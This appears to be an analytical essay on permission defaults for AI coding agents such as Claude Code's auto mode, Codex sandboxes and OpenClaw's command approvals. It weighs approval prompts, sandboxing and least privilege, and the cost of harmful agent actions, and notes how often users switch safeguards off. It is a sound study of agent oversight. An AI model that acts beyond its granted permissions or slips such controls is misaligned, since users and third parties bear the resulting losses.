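Anthropic presents auto mode as a way to get more done as well as a safety measure. It reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. The post doesn't describe the comparison group. Heavy users may have switched first, and an agent that nobody interrupts can split the same work into more pull requests. The figure is therefore weak evidence that auto mode makes people more productive. Anthropic's decision to publish it is still good evidence that the company expects customers to care about productivity.

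Its examples also show that a prompt can delay work by much more than five seconds. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished code in the morning. If an agent stopped for approval at 2 am, it would lose the rest of the night. Anthropic says that auto mode makes its newer models more practical to leave running for hours. As agents become capable of longer jobs, each prompt can hold up more work, so the pressure to remove prompts will probably grow even if users stay as patient as they are now.

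But competition doesn't explain the differences between products very well. If it did, the companies with the most revenue at stake should have the loosest defaults, but OpenClaw, which is free, has the loosest of the six. OpenAI put Codex in a sandbox, although sandboxes prevent agents from completing some tasks, and Meta delayed Muse to make it more secure.

Vendors also compete for the trust of corporate software buyers. Anthropic left auto mode off for Enterprise customers at first so that their administrators could review the change. NVIDIA promotes NemoClaw largely for its restrictions. In OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO auto mode for exec approvals*, the maintainers call their reviewer the better fit for companies, then add, "We are not forcing that switch yet." Their wording suggests they were worried about imposing a change on existing users, which is a separate concern from competition.

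### Authority that programs inherit

An ordinary program runs with the rights of the person who starts it. A user's spreadsheet program could delete her photographs, but she has little reason to worry, because its developers decided in advance what it does. An agent started the same way gets the same rights, even though its next action may depend on an email from a stranger.

This tradition makes full access the easy choice for developers, because an agent built as a normal program can reach everything its user can without extra work. A sandbox, however, has to work on each operating system and can break tools that expect access to the whole disk. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents still depend on the permission systems of ordinary operating systems, which offer little fine-grained control.

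Tradition explains why agents were unrestricted at first better than it explains why some still are. Computer scientists have long recommended least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the access its task requires. Phones already require the user's permission before an app can use the camera or location. Codex restricts an agent with the sandboxing tools of the user's operating system, so developers can do this on existing computers.

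They do lack a ready-made permission system that suits ordinary users. Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposals, most of them from academic papers, that let a user's own preferences determine what the agent may do. They looked for three qualities:

- Twelve proposals required little effort from the user, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting what she would want.
- Eleven expressed the rules in a precise, formal way.
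- Twelve enforced the rules without leaving the decision to a language model.

None of the proposals had all three qualities. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which the commercial products mostly handled better. Michael and Roesner think all three qualities can be combined, since several proposals already have two. Until someone builds a system that does so, vendors have to choose between rules that are easy to write and rules that software can enforce exactly.

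Having a model translate between the two doesn't yet solve this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites AgentSpec, a system in which a model writes formal rules, and reports that it produced only about 71% of the rules needed. The paper also finds that people who can't program usually get the weakest enforcement, because their rules are sentences that the model may not follow. This helps explain why home users have a poor choice of controls, but they can benefit from a sandbox that is already on without writing any rules.

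### Losses that fall on other people

The cost model so far includes only the user's own losses. A harmful action can also damage a colleague's work or, as in Matt Robb's keyboard sale, send a stranger across town for nothing.

With the same values as before, the average tester's prompt pays for itself once the total loss exceeds about $6,100, made up of the user's own $5,000 loss and $1,100 of harm to other people. If a mistake costs other people $15,000, the prompt prevents an average of $0.272 in losses, more than three times its cost. But only $0.068 of this is the user's, so she has the same reason as before to switch the prompt off.

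The vendor usually pays for neither the user's loss nor anyone else's, but it may lose customers if approval prompts annoy them. Bad publicity gives it some reason to care about both kinds of loss. European law won't require secure defaults until December 2027.

Muse fits this explanation, since its safeguards protect its user's money more strictly than a stranger's time. In the practitioner survey, however, 30.8% said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. If people ignored other people's losses, one might expect them to be less careful with their employer's systems than with their own. Perhaps they are more careful at work because their employer can hold them responsible for its losses, so they bear part of those losses themselves.

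Harm to others can't be the main reason that OpenClaw's command settings are so permissive. The default is loosest for commands on a personal computer, where a bad command mostly threatens the owner's own files and accounts. Harm to others is still a good reason to regulate defaults.

### Strict defaults that people switch off

Vendors can also argue that a strict default doesn't protect users who turn it off. Claude Code's old default offers some support for this, since by August a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. According to Anthropic, the share of users with hand-written shell permissions had been growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were making its engineers more likely to skip the checks entirely.

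The protection a default provides is roughly its catch rate multiplied by the share of people who leave it on. A slightly weaker check can therefore be the better default if fewer people turn it off. In a hypothetical case, a check that catches 95% of harmful actions but that a quarter of users turn off stops about 71% overall, while one that catches 89% and that a tenth turn off stops about 80%.

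The argument works much better for prompts than for sandboxes. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, a figure that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* repeats. If that is right, the sandbox put stricter limits on what the agent could reach and also interrupted users less, but Anthropic still left it off by default. The risk of annoying users with prompts doesn't explain that choice, though Anthropic may have had other good reasons, such as tools that fail inside the sandbox.

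Research on security warnings supports the distinction. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings and responded differently depending on how a warning was presented. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares agent prompts with browser warnings about insecure connections. Its claim that users clicked through more than 90% of these warnings is doubtful, because the study it cites is about how professional security analysts view alarms. More usefully, it reports that researchers simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic, after which more people heeded the warnings.

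Safe defaults are harder to choose for an agent than for a browser, however. An insecure connection is a problem for nearly everyone who visits the site, but a user may want a folder deleted. Agent vendors can copy browsers by showing fewer warnings and making safe choices automatically, but they can't write one list of bad commands that suits everybody.

The default effect is people's tendency to keep whatever setting applies if they do nothing. They may not know the setting exists, may not want to spend time on it, or may take the default as the vendor's recommendation. Most Claude Code users had loosened their prompts by August, which shows that the effect is weak when changing a setting takes one click in the middle of a task. To turn on a sandbox, by contrast, a user has to know about it and go looking for it, usually before anything has gone wrong.

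Even users who try to set up safeguards can make mistakes. OpenClaw's security audit checks for sandboxes that users have configured but not turned on. These users might well believe that the agent is confined when it has full access to their computers.

People are therefore more likely to correct a default that is too strict than one that is too lax. They loosen a strict default because it annoys them, but nothing prompts them to tighten a lax one until it causes harm, so those who would have wanted more protection tend to keep it. The survey of 21 products found the same pattern within sessions. Most products made it easy to widen an agent's permissions, and users rarely narrowed them again. If people keep dismissing prompts, that is a good reason for agents to ask less often, but it doesn't justify giving agents full access by default for new users.

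Anthropic could measure how much its default matters. It has published figures on people who loosened their settings, but not on people who tightened them. It could compare new users who joined in the weeks before the 14 August change with those who joined in the weeks after, since the two groups differ mainly in when they signed up. Auto mode was initially optional for the earlier group and the default for the later one. If most users in the earlier group kept their original setting until their default changed, and most in the later group kept theirs for a similar period, the default would account for much of the difference in protection between the groups.
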